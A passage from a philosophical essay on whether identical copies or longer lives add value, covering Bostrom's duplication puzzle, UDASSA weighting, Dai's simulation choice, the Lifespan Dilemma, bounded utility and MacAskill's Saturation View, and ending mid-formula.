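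Another way is to insulate everything at once, starting with a sheet too thin to block anything and gradually thickening it. Bostrom treats the imperfect insulation as a set of devices that each let a signal across with probability P. When P is 1 there is one computer, and when P is 0 there are two. In between, even if P is large, every device might by chance block its signals throughout the run, and the halves would then behave exactly like two separate computers.

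### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom asks whether a single computer with unreliable parts has the same experience as a reliable one if, by luck, it goes through the same steps. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each gate gets this right 99 per cent of the time. The chance of a thousand operations without an error is then about one in 23,000, so such a computer will occasionally go through exactly the same thousand steps as a reliable one.

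The answer may depend on why the gates are unreliable. Suppose each gate contains a sound mechanism that a separate fault sometimes disables. If no fault occurred during the run, the computer carried out the program. If faults occurred but the disabled gates happened to give the right outputs, the computer only appeared to carry it out.

The difficult case is a computer built from gates that have no reliable mechanism inside and are by nature only 99 per cent likely to give the right output. We can imagine a series of such computers, each slightly less reliable than the last, ending with one whose gates give outputs unrelated to their inputs, and suppose that each computer happens to run perfectly. The first computer has the experience and the last does not, but Bostrom finds it implausible that a minute loss of reliability would suddenly remove the whole experience. The experience can't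 disappear piece by piece either, because all the parts are equally unreliable. He concludes that the whole experience can be present to a degree.

A computer might then have 0.85 of an experience without it feeling faint or incomplete. If the amount of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, the pain feels exactly the same. Bostrom says there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two people have exactly the same pain.

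One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer has the experience. Bostrom replies that fractions could still make our rough concept of a mind more precise. He also points out that the puzzle arises with just one computer, so those who reject Duplication face it too.

The number of physical copies of an experience could matter even if it is not well defined. An EA Forum post, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, describes what it calls the Ignore-Copies view, which holds that the number cannot matter because it is not well defined. But a forest has no exact number of trees, since some saplings and joined trunks are borderline cases, and a forest with about a million trees still has more than one with about a hundred. Similarly, a half-insulated computer may be a borderline case between one computer and two, but a million computers in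 separate buildings are clearly more than one.

### What the two views do to the offer

If Duplication is true, 3^^^^3 lock-step copies have 3^^^^3 experiences at every moment. Counting each copy as only 0.85 of an experience makes no practical difference, since the total is still 0.85 × 3^^^^3. An agent whose utility is proportional to the amount of satisfied experience should therefore accept the offer at absurdly long odds. But Duplication doesn't determine how much these experiences are worth. Ben, who thinks two copies provide nearly all the good that any number could, can agree that there are 3^^^^3 experiences and deny that those beyond the first two add much value.

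If Unification is true, the 3^^^^3 lock-step copies share one experience at any moment, so they provide no more experience than a single copy. The agent would kneel for a single copy only at odds better than one in a million. The second copy would add nothing, so the LessWrong commenter's "less than double" would be generous.

The stranger can get round this by varying the copies. He might hang a different picture on each copy's wall, so that no two have the same experience. If Unification is true, each of these experiences still counts in full, because only exactly identical ones merge. Four hundred independent yes-or-no details are enough to make 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, different lives. If the probability that he will deliver is 10^-100, an agent who values each different life at 1 expects to gain about 2.6 × 10^20 and should kneel.

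On this view, a copy adds nothing if it is identical, but a whole new experience if a single detail differs. A theory in which value falls gradually as lives become more alike, such as the one in *The Saturation View*, avoids this jump.

Even the varied copies would be worthless in Bostrom's infinite universe, because they would add no human experience that wouldn't occur somewhere anyway. Kneeling wouldn't add any discomfort to the world either, so an agent who cared only about which experiences occur would have no reason to accept the offer, refuse it, or do anything else.

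### Why so many copies must repeat

The stranger can create only finitely many different human-sized minds. Zuboff recalls discussing a story by Arthur C. Clarke in which two friends reason that an infinite universe must contain endless duplicates of every finite event, because events can differ noticeably in only finitely many ways. A similar argument applies to minds. If B bits are enough to record the complete state of a mind, it has at most 2^B possible states. If more than 2^B such minds exist at once, at least two must be in the same state.

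A rough figure for B is enough, because even a huge overestimate is small enough. If B is a googol, which is a hundred billion billion bits for every atom in the known universe, the number of possible states is 2^(10^100), which is less than a tower of five threes. The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, is so much larger that even if he spread his copies evenly over all the possible states, the number in each state would be practically indistinguishable from 3^^^^3.

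An experience may last for some time, so we should also count sequences of states. A mind with B bits that goes through T states in a row has at most 2^(B × T) possible histories. Suppose it has a googol bits and changes state a googol times per second for a century. The exponent is about 3 × 10^209, and the number of possible histories is still less than a tower of five threes.

A mind of fixed size can live through only a finite number of different centuries, so one copy living for 3^^^^3 years would have to repeat entire centuries, most of them an unimaginable number of times. If the copy and its surroundings formed a closed, deterministic system, then once the system returned to an earlier state, the same events would repeat in the same order forever. The stranger could break this loop by sending in new events from outside, but the copy would still have to repeat centuries.

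The stranger promises 3^^^^3 copies that each live for 3^^^^3 years, so he could still make every life different as a whole. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and for lives this long it exceeds the number of copies. The lives would be like very long books that arrange the same limited stock of chapters in different orders. The copies could never notice this, because their memories could hold only a tiny part of a life.

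He could give the copies larger memories, but a mind needs log₂(3^^^^3) bits to have 3^^^^3 different states, and that number is still unimaginably large. It's hard to see how a mind of that size could be a copy of the person who was asked to kneel.

If Unification is true, the limit on different experiences caps the value of the offer, even for an agent who values every different experience equally, but the cap is much too high to protect the agent. Suppose B is only a million bits, less than an ordinary digital photograph takes up, and each state provides an experience with a utility of 1. Kneeling loses the agent one millionth of a unit of utility, or about 2^-20, so the agent would kneel unless the probability that the stranger was honest was below about 2^-1,000,020, the chance of correctly guessing 1,000,020 coin tosses in a row. Many of the possible states would be miserable or involve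 no experience, but we have already seen that 2^400 good lives are enough to make the offer tempting at odds of one in 10^100.

### Weighting copies by how easily a program can find them

A third view counts identical copies separately but gives them weights that add up to a finite total. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, came up with this idea and later moved away from it, as he explains in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Its adherents call it UDASSA, short for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption.

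In *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney, a cryptographer who defended the view, defines the weight of a string of bits as the probability that a universal Turing machine outputs it when given a random program. A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. If a string can describe an experience, the experience has a weight too.

Suppose we choose each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin. The chance of getting a particular program p, which is ℓ(p) bits long, is 2^-ℓ(p). The weight of an experience x is therefore

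w(x) = the sum of 2^-ℓ(p) over all programs p that output x.

The shortest programs therefore matter most. The weights are probabilities of different outputs of the same machine, so they can't add up to more than 1, however many copies the stranger makes.

A program might produce your experience by first generating a universe and then pointing to your brain in it. If the stranger makes 1,024 copies that are all equally easy to find, the program needs ten extra bits to specify one of them. Each copy then contributes 1/1,024 as much as a single copy would, so all of them together have the same weight as one. A reader commenting on Dai's post applies the same reasoning to 90 duplicates, where specifying which one you are takes log2(90), or about 6.5, extra bits.

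The total weight may rise if some of the new copies are easier to find than you are, but the increase is limited. If it takes ℓ bits to point to you within your universe, your share of the weight there is about 2^-ℓ, so all the copies in that universe can have at most about 2^ℓ times your weight. Picking out one of 10^80 equally accessible places takes about 266 bits, which would put the ceiling at around 10^80 times your weight. If your weight corresponds to a utility of 1, the break-even probability is 10^-86. You would then kneel for the stranger at a credence of 2^-140 but refuse at 10^-100.

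The total weight of a long life is limited for the same reason. Specifying a moment in a later year generally takes more bits, so the weights of the years add up to a finite total.

The view also offers a way to deal with Bostrom's wires. A program could already point to the upper or lower half of the wire before anyone inserted the insulation, so inserting it need not add any weight. But by the same reasoning, a mind that runs on thick wires should count for more than the same mind on thin wires, because thick wires have more parts to point to. That is hard to believe, since the mind would notice no difference.

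Copies with simple labels would also have an unfair advantage. If the stranger numbered his copies, a program could describe number 1,000,000 more briefly than number 736,291, so the happiness of copy 1,000,000 would count for more, even if both lived identical lives. It's unclear why the length of a label should matter so much, or why the shortest program would use labels at all. Nobody knows what the shortest programs look like, so the figure of 266 bits is only an illustration.

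The weights also depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Dai points out that there are infinitely many, with nothing to show that any one of them is right. A translator between two machines has a fixed length, but even 300 extra bits would change a weight by a factor of 10^90, enough to reverse the decision about kneeling.

Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discusses another difficulty that Dai had raised. The universal distribution gives zero probability to halting oracles, devices that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, because no ordinary computer can do this. Anyone who isn't absolutely certain that such devices are impossible therefore has a reason not to rely on the distribution.

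Dai's own objection to the self-selection part begins with a mad scientist who has uploaded you into a computer. He throws a fair ten-sided die, and if it lands on 0 he makes 90 more copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right he will support your family. There would be 91 of you if the die landed on 0 and only one for each of the other nine results, so self-selection implies a probability of 91 per cent that it landed on 0. But Dai would still answer "no", because he cares about whether the family is supported, and that answer helps them in nine cases out of ten regardless of the number of copies.

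In the discussion after Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Finney replied that you should also answer "no" if the scientist created 91 different people. This seems right, and if so, the example shows nothing special about identical copies. The example also differs from the stranger's offer. The scientist's reward goes to your family, so the copies affect only what you should believe about the die, whereas the stranger offers the copies themselves as the reward.

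Dai concluded more broadly that the weights could simply express how much a person cares about different outcomes, and so could differ between people. The finite total would then reflect an agent's preferences and would not limit how much experience the stranger could create. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai returned to the value of such copies, using a choice between simulations.

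## What more copies or more years are worth to the person offered them

Dai's choice involves Omega, a perfectly reliable being that turns up in many thought experiments about decisions. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Omega tells you that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. All of them started in the same state and have stayed in lock-step ever since, so Omega is speaking to a hundred of you at once. The organisation that maintains the computers has nearly run out of money, and you must choose between two plans:

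A. The organisation shuts down 99 of the simulations and keeps the last one running until the universe ends.

B. The organisation bets its remaining money at fair odds of 99 to 1. If it wins, it keeps all 100 simulations running. If it loses, it shuts them all down.

Both plans leave one simulation running on average. Someone who values every copy equally gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so they have no reason to prefer either. With the low ceiling, where N copies have a utility of 2N/(N + 1), A still has a utility of 1, but B has only 0.01 × 200/101, or about 0.02.

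Dai preferred A and guessed that most people would too. He attributed this to what he called "identical copy immortality", the intuition that extra identical copies add little value and that losing some matters little as long as one survives.

### How much we can infer from a preference for A

Most of the people who replied also preferred A, though not always for Dai's reason. One pointed out that choosing A doesn't reduce your own chance of survival. You can't tell which simulation you are in, so yours has a one per cent chance of surviving under either plan, but A also guarantees that some copy survives. Another found it very intuitive that 100 copies have 100 times as much experience as one, and would still recommend A, even to someone 99 per cent sure that a surviving copy is no benefit.

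If A is free, people may choose it just to break a tie, so we can't infer much from their choice about how quickly their utility levels off. A better test would be to raise the chance of winning the bet until they switched to B. Someone who was only breaking a tie should switch by the time the chance reaches two per cent. Someone with a utility of log2(N + 1) wouldn't switch until about 15 per cent, and someone with the low ceiling wouldn't until just over 50 per cent.

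One commenter called indifference between A and B "counterintuitive but not wrong", and asked what we would say if somebody richer were certain to keep another 50 copies running. Indifference then seems more reasonable. As a check, the commenter added a plan C, in which the organisation switches off all 100 simulations and spends the money having a good time. Any reasoning that also made us indifferent to C would have to be wrong.

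With the 50 safe copies, the low ceiling gives A a utility of 1.9615, B 1.9610 and C 1.9608. If one copy is worth thirty good years, the difference between A and C is about eight days. An agent with the low ceiling therefore comes close to failing the commenter's test, because it would give up all hundred simulations for a pleasant fortnight. That trade would be monstrous if the simulations are full of people, though sensible if they are only spare copies.

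Thirteen years later, a reader asked whether anyone else thought B was obviously right. Under A, each copy agrees to the certain death of 99 others while secretly hoping to be the survivor, whereas under B they all face the danger together and may all be saved. The expected number of deaths is 99 either way, so this reader cares about how the copies share the risk. That matters only if the copies are something like other people to one another.

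### The poll, and a grenade

In a LessWrong poll of June 2010, "What value extra copies?", respondents were asked how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe to create one more copy of themselves, living in its own identical world and never in contact with theirs. The question covered both lock-step copies and copies that merely had the same chances of various futures. Roko (2010), in *MWI, copies and probability*, reported that the overwhelming opinion was that neither kind had much value.

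One participant, Sly, put the value of extra copies at zero, because a copy of yourself that you can't interact with is no different to you from a copy of someone else. Another would dig for a day to get the first extra copy, which would be vaguely reassuring, and perhaps two more hours for the second, but wouldn't dig for any more. If a day's digging takes ten hours, two or more copies are worth about 1.2 times as much as one to this person. A third valued a copy's life as much as their own, and would dig as long to create a copy as to avoid dying.

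The poll's respondents were readers of a single forum who chose to answer, and they were offered copies with lives exactly as good as their own. The stranger's copies would have everything they wanted, so you could reasonably refuse to dig for another life like yours and still want a perfect one to exist.

Roko argued that the popular answer conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world constantly splits into branches where different things happen. Suppose someone throws a grenade at Sly that kills him in half of the branches and gives him $100 in the other half. If copies he can't interact with are worth nothing to him, the surviving Sly should thank the thrower for the money and ask for another grenade.

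Several commenters replied that the grenade threatens Sly's own future, whereas a copy in another galaxy is not part of it. One noted that the grenade would be just as unwelcome if it depended on an ordinary random device, which creates no copies.

Dai saw three intuitions that can't all be right: that we value copies of ourselves in other quantum branches, that we don't value copies that are merely elsewhere in space, and that we ought to value both kinds in the same way. He thought giving up the third would make our values look rather arbitrary, though he allowed that human values might just be complicated.

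There is a less arbitrary reason to give it up. As Roko explains, the branches get thinner as they divide, and together they are always as thick as the trunk. Someone who cares about branches in proportion to their thickness therefore has a fixed total to care about, however often the world splits. The stranger's copies would add to that total. But a believer in many worlds can't ignore copies altogether, because *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that doing so would undermine some of the most appealing explanations of where quantum probabilities come from.

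### Insurance, projects and company

One reason to want copies of oneself is the same as for backing up files. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 0.9 with one copy, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three. Two copies are then worth only 1.1 times as much as one, and no number is worth more than about 1.11 times as much. For a person who already exists and faces a 10 per cent risk, any number of copies can add at most a tenth of a life. If kneeling is as bad as losing a millionth of a life, that person should kneel for insurance only if the chance that the stranger delivers is better than one in 100,000.

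How many copies you need depends on what might go wrong. *The Anonymity of Crowds* (2010) discusses LOCKSS, a system in which many libraries keep copies of the same digital documents. Its developers put the minimum at about seven, with many caveats, and complain that people quote the number as if it applied to every system. If each copy had an independent 10 per cent risk of being lost, seven copies would leave one chance in ten million of losing them all. Protecting a document from a government trying to suppress it would take many more, because the government can pressure a handful of librarians but not a crowd.

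Copies also help less when one event can destroy them all. If the chance of such an event is one per cent, no number of copies can raise the chance of survival above 99 per cent. Lock-step copies share most of their dangers. A commenter on Dai's post observed that if one of them commits suicide, they all do, at the same moment. A bullet inside the simulation would also kill them all. Such copies protect you only against computer failure, and a small fault might end the lock-step. According to *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, an online discussion, a lost network packet or a memory error can throw off the timing and make two simulations diverge.

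The value of copies as insurance levels off only if you want to survive for a fixed time. Suppose that each copy lasts ten years on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment. The last of N copies then fails, on average, after 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) years. A googol copies would last only about 2,300 years, but the sum grows without limit as N increases, so someone who wanted to be represented in the universe for as long as possible would always gain something from more copies.

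A second reason is that copies could lead the lives you would otherwise have to give up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines dividing into two people when he strongly wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher. One could pursue each career, and each could take pride in the other's success, as parents do in their children's. But if he most wanted to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both to write it. And if he wanted to elope with someone who wanted only one companion, the two would have to compete.

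A third copy might become a composer and a fourth a surgeon, but most people would run out of careers they badly want long before the hundredth. The stranger could give each copy its own beloved, but he couldn't fulfill a wish about the world you live in separately for each copy. If you want malaria to end, that wish can come true at most once, however many copies of you live elsewhere.

Copies would also provide company. One participant in the poll wanted at least eleven copies who could all talk to one another, each with a different line of work. Another imagined the copies founding a commune and buying a mansion, and said that identical twins seem to get a lot out of having a twin. The value of company levels off too, since nobody could get to know a million copies.

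The stranger offers almost none of this. The copies he offers would outlive you, which is a kind of insurance, but they would run outside the Matrix, where they couldn't look after your children, show you their novels or keep you company. One of Dai's commenters wanted somebody to go on living this life, and also wanted their own particular lump of matter to go on living it. Once the first was certain, they saw no difference between one copy and 3^^^3 copies, unless one of them was that lump of matter. Because such a person already exists, they would have little reason to kneel. The offer is in your interest only if the copies' satisfaction is in some sense yours.

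### Whether you would benefit from a copy's satisfaction

In Parfit's main example, surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each of his two brothers' bodies, and both people who wake up have his memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and he concludes that he would be neither. But he denies that this is anything like dying. On his view, what matters in ordinary survival is psychological continuity with the right kind of cause, and he would have that with both of them. We would call it identity if only one of them existed.

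Parfit even suggests that division might be better than ordinary survival, the simplest reason being "the doubling of the years to be lived". One could object that he gains nothing if he will be neither of the resulting people, because his ambition was to become a novelist himself. Parfit answers that this assumes a further fact about which of them he will be. There could be such a fact if a person were a separate entity like a Cartesian soul, but he thinks all the evidence is against that. Once we know what happens to the brain and the memories, it doesn't matter whether we call the novelist "Parfit".

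*What counts as death*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, takes a similar view. Its author would care about copies of himself as he normally does about his future selves, and thinks he would be all of them in one sense and none of them in another.

If this is right, a copy made from you as you kneel continues your life as much as the person who gets up and walks away does, and the offer appeals to ordinary self-interest. But a thousand continuations may not be a thousand times as good as one. Parfit writes that what fundamentally matters is whether he will be related in this way to at least one future person, and that it is "relatively trivial" whether there is another. This is close to Dai's intuition. The doubled years of life are a reason to value a second continuation more, but Parfit doesn't say how much more.

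Finney changed his mind about whether the number of copies matters. In a mailing-list exchange on quantum immortality, Jacques Mallah argued that if someone kills 50 of your 100 copies, you are 50 per cent likely to be killed. Finney (1998) replied that if the copies are identical, you are still alive. In a later post he moved away from the belief that the number of copies doesn't matter, because he couldn't reconcile it with the value of making people happy.

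A commenter on Dai's post proposed that an agent about to copy itself should average the utilities its later selves will have, a rule that lies between ignoring extra copies and adding them up. The commenter imagines an artificial mind at a cinema, where it can give up 10 units of utility to see a film worth 100. For 1,000 units, the owner offers to make ten thousand copies of the mind, show them all the film and then merge them back into one. If we add up their enjoyment, the offer is worth a million units. The average is still 100, and the commenter thinks a sane mind would decline.

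To apply this rule to the stranger's copies, let the utility of your own life going on as before be 0 and the utility of a satisfied copy's life be 2. The average is 1 with one copy, 4/3 with two, and 2N/(N + 1) with N, which is exactly the low ceiling and always stays below 2. Someone who reasons this way has a principled reason to say that 3^^^^3 copies have less than double the utility of two. For them, adding copies is like buying more tickets in a draw for a satisfied life, where the chance of winning can't exceed 100%.

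Another reader of the post proposes that the original and the copies should share one person's moral weight, so that nobody could win an election by making a million copies of themselves. Sharing it equally would produce the same curve.

If your life has a utility of 3 and you make a copy whose life has a utility of 2, the average falls to 2.5. Averaging counts this as a loss, which is strange because the copy is happy and you are no worse off. Averaging also does not limit the value of the offer unless there is a limit to how good a single copy's life can be, and the stranger promises each copy an unimaginably long life.

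### Whether more years keep adding value

Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra happy years is bounded, but they mention Bernard Williams as the classic defender of the view that it is. Williams discussed Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42 for 300 years. By then, everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is frozen with boredom, refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

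According to Williams, our reason to go on living comes from what he called categorical desires. Wanting to finish a book or see your children grow up is a reason to stay alive, while wanting a comfortable bed is only a reason to have one while you live. If your character stays the same, you will eventually exhaust your categorical desires. If it changes enough to supply new ones, the life they lead to may have little to do with anything you want now.

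One reply is that boredom depends more on the person than on the number of years. Some people return to the same friends, music and walks all their lives without tiring of them. The copies the stranger offers would also forget nearly all of such a long life, so a copy's favourite quartet might seem new to it every thousand years. And a person's character can change gradually, so that at each stage they look forward to the next, as children do when growing up.

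Forgetting makes it harder to value the years linearly. If someone forgets their past every thousand years, their life is much like a series of copies who live one after another. Suppose they think that two copies living at the same time provide most of the good that any number could. They would then need a reason to think that ten living in a row are ten times as good as one.

If Williams is right about you, the stranger's promise may be impossible to keep. At some point your extrapolated volition would be to stop, and he couldn't fully satisfy it while running the copy for another 3^^^^3 years. But he could instead offer 3^^^^3 copies who live for eighty years each, since a limit on how long one life is worth living doesn't limit how many such lives are worth having.

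### The devil's deals

Williams's argument suggests that the utility of a longer life eventually stops rising and may even fall. Suppose instead that each further year adds some utility, but less than the one before, and that the total has a ceiling. We can test this with a story from Beckstead and Thomas. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, so that deal n gives you 10^n years with probability 0.999^n.

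Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and takes away only a thousandth of your chance of getting them, so it seems timid to refuse. But accepting 50,000 exchanges seems reckless, because you end up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

An agent that values every year equally accepts every exchange, because each one multiplies its expected years by 9.99. Another agent might assign T years a utility of T/(T + 1,000), which is 1/2 at 1,000 years and approaches 1 as T grows.

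| Deal | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.4985 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9852 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.9940 | 0.9930 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.9930 | 0.9929 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 10^-21 | below 10^-21 |

The agent stops at deal 6, with a 99.4 per cent chance of living for a million years, because the next deal would raise the utility of the prize by 0.09 per cent but lower its probability by 0.1 per cent.

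If H years get an agent halfway to its utility ceiling, it keeps trading while its ticket is for fewer than about 899 × H years. When H is 10^36 instead of 1,000, the agent stops at deal 39, still with about a 96 per cent chance of getting the years. Each extra zero in H adds only one more deal, so even a very high ceiling ends the trading early. H would have to be 10^1000 to bring the chance down to 37 per cent. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its years, with no ceiling, also stops after about a thousand deals, with roughly the same 37 per cent chance.

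Yet the ceiling with H = 10^36 hardly protects the agent from the stranger, because he asks for much less than the devil does. By deal 39, the devil is asking for a thousandth of a prize that is already almost as good as any prize could be, while the stranger wants the equivalent of sixteen minutes. Sixteen minutes have a utility of about 3 × 10^-41 to this agent, so it will give them up for 3^^^^3 years if the stranger's chance of delivering is any higher than that. When H is 1,000, the chance has to be better than one in 33 million.

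Beckstead and Thomas object that a ceiling on the value of happy years makes people far too cautious. They compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years take you close enough to the ceiling, the ceiling implies that you should choose the first gamble and give up the chance of a vastly longer life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

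Whether the ceiling leads to this depends on its height. When H is 1,000, going from 10^10 years to 10^80 adds about 10^-7 to the utility, while a second of good life is worth about 3 × 10^-11. The agent would therefore choose the second gamble, unless a second of misery were as bad as fifty minutes of happiness are good. But the objection still works with larger numbers. If the first gamble offered 10^14 years, the same agent would choose it, even if a second of misery were only as bad as a second of happiness is good. That does seem too cautious, although nobody has much intuition about the difference between 10^14 years and 10^80.

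### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, a 2009 puzzle based on an argument of Dai's, is a harsher series of trades. You begin with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, Omega will increase the prize to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply your chance of getting it by 0.999999, which leaves you with 79.99992 per cent. Omega then offers to do the same again for free.

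After about 2.3 billion exchanges, you have one chance in 10^1000 of living for a number of years that takes an exponent tower of more than two billion tens to write down. Omega now offers to sell you back your original gamble for another penny, so accepting would return you to where you started at a total cost of two cents.

Omega takes away a millionth of your chance each time, where the devil takes a thousandth, and Omega's prizes grow much faster. Even an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its lifespan keeps accepting, because the logarithm of each new lifespan is the whole of the old one. Its utility jumps from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) at the first exchange. An agent whose utility was only the number of tens in the tower of exponents would stop after about a million exchanges, with a 29 per cent chance of survival, but Omega can offer such an agent prizes that grow faster still.

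An agent with a ceiling refuses the first exchange. Even when H is 10^36, a life of 10^(10^10) years falls short of the ceiling by far less than one part in a million, so nothing Omega could add would make up for losing a millionth of the chance. An agent without a ceiling can also be consistent, but only if it keeps its one chance in 10^1000 and refuses to trade it back for the original gamble. Yudkowsky thought the answers to some similar puzzles were obvious, but he admitted that this one confused him.

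### Offers paid in other goods

Someone who wants no more copies or years may still want other things. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post defending bounded utility, discusses an objection from a reader called mhampton. If additional people add less and less value, you can turn down a stranger who offers to create vast numbers of happy copies of Alice for five dollars. But the stranger could instead offer to create one copy of Alice and give her an unimaginable amount of utility.

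The author answers that such an amount doesn't seem well defined. When he imagines better and better utopias, every kind of improvement seems to approach an optimum, whether it adds happy people or makes one person extremely happy. His values don't feel like those of someone who cares only about the number of paper clips, for whom each additional clip improves the world as much as the last. mhampton partly agrees, reasoning that in a finite time a person can at most be happy at every moment or have every preference satisfied, so any further good must come from more time or more people. But mhampton wonders whether this impression merely reflects how we get used to whatever we have.

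The stranger in the Matrix has already promised to satisfy the copies' volition fully, so he can't offer more satisfaction to a mind with the same wishes. He could offer a larger mind that wishes for more, but it is doubtful that you would benefit. The reason is the one Williams gave, that the mind that enjoyed it might have little in common with yours.

An agent who wants to be safe from every such offer needs an upper limit on its total utility. Suppose that N copies who each live for T years have a utility of 2N/(N + 1) × T/30. Adding copies can never raise this above T/15, but the stranger can raise it without limit by offering even one copy a longer life. Limiting the value of each good separately may not be enough either. If there are infinitely many kinds of good, and each can contribute up to 1, the total has no limit, and the stranger can keep adding kinds.

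He can also offer to help other people. You can't work out how much strangers' lives are worth by averaging over your future selves or by considering the boredom of Elina Makropulos. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on value less plausible for helping others than for a person's own extra years. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving n lives by a certain amount is n times as good as improving one. One of Dai's commenters similarly argued that preferring A in the case of the hundred simulations is a matter of self-interest, and that an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent.

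The copies are people too, whether or not their happiness benefits you, and the last would enjoy its life as much as the first. If you refuse to kneel because you already have enough copies for your own purposes, the stranger can ask you to kneel for the copies' sake. To still refuse, you would need a reason to think that each additional happy life adds less value to the world when it is so similar to the others.

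## The Saturation View: similar lives adding less and less value

The simplest theory of how good a world is provides no such reason. On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it:

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where each u is one person's lifetime wellbeing. A life has a wellbeing of zero if it is neither worth living nor worth ending. Every copy the stranger makes therefore adds its full wellbeing, however many others there are, and an agent that maximises the expected value of the world should kneel at almost any odds.

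The total view is attractive because it counts each person's good in full. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about which populations are better than others, Greaves gives the basic thought that lives worth living are good things, and more of a good thing is generally better. You also don't need to know who else has existed to judge whether one more happy life would be a gain. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that, on this view, your wellbeing matters for your own sake, so nobody else's happiness can make yours count for less.

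The best-known problem with the total view is the repugnant conclusion about lives barely worth living. A less familiar one is what Forethought calls the Monoculture Problem. If a fixed stock of resources can support minds that are easy to copy, the total view implies that we should find whichever life yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources and make only copies of it.

### Earlier theories that discount numbers

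Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed that extra people have more value when the population is small than when it is large. Hurka's analogy was with endangered species. We go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few of them, and perhaps something similar is true of people. Greaves gives the formula as

V = average wellbeing × g(n),

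where n is the number of people who ever live and g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. In small populations this behaves like the total view. In large ones g is almost flat, so only the average matters.

Ng (1989) examined the same kind of formula in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* but found the repugnant conclusion compelling and kept the total view for impartial comparisons between future generations.

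Multiplying by the average has an awkward result. In a large population, adding a happy person who is slightly less happy than average lowers the average and hardly raises g, so the world gets worse. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, found a formula that avoids this. Line up all the happy people from best off to worst off, and let

V = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …,

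where r is slightly greater than 1. Adding a happy person now always makes the world better, yet any number of people with the same wellbeing k have a value below k × r/(r − 1). If r is 1.01, they can never be worth more than 101 such people would be on the total view.

Sider did not recommend this theory, because it favours the well off. Greaves gives the example of Jim, with a wellbeing of 100, and Bob, with 20. If r is 2, which exaggerates the effect, their combined value is 100 + 10 = 110. Sharing their wellbeing equally would lower it to 60 + 30 = 90. Even if both had 65, it would be only 97.5.

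In all these theories the discount depends only on how many people there are and how well off they are. The ten-billionth person adds just as little if she is unlike anyone who has ever lived as if she is a copy of her neighbour. This makes a low ceiling hard to believe for people in general, though someone might accept one for copies. If the value of N people followed the low ceiling, 2N/(N + 1), the ten-billionth would add about 2 × 10^-20, compared with 1 for the first.

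In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) turned this kind of doubt into an argument. Even if humanity's future is enormous and splendid, adding one happy present-day professor to human history would surely not make it worse. But she would lower the average, so g must still be rising fast enough to make up for it. In an earlier draft, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) calculated figures for g(n) = n^α, which has diminishing returns but no ceiling. If two trillion people ever live and are on average three times as well off as the professor, α must be at least 0.67. But then about 32 million people with a wellbeing of 0.1 are better than 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 100, so giving up the total view to avoid such judgements would gain little.

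The stranger can also easily get around Hurka's formula, because it limits how much value he can add by making more copies but not how much he can add by giving each copy a longer happy life.

### A landscape of experiences

The Saturation View applies the discount to similar lives. In April 2026, Forethought published a draft on the view by the philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea with Christian Tarsney. They are working on a fuller academic paper, and according to the draft, details will change.

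MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to the points on a colour wheel, with a lamp above each point. When somebody has a good experience, current flows to the lamp above that kind of experience and, more weakly, to the lamps nearby. Each increase in current brightens a lamp less than the previous increase did, and no lamp can exceed a certain brightness. The total light represents the value of the world.

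The formal version begins with a space of types. A type is a kind of experience, defined by features such as whether it is joyful or awestruck, simple or complex, visual or tactile, and by what it is about. An experience's type does not include how good it is. A distance d between types measures how different they are.

Each experience i has a type tᵢ and a wellbeing uᵢ. The intensity at a point s of the landscape is the sum of all the good experiences near it, with closer ones counting for more:

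I(s) = the sum of uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s)/Rᵢ).

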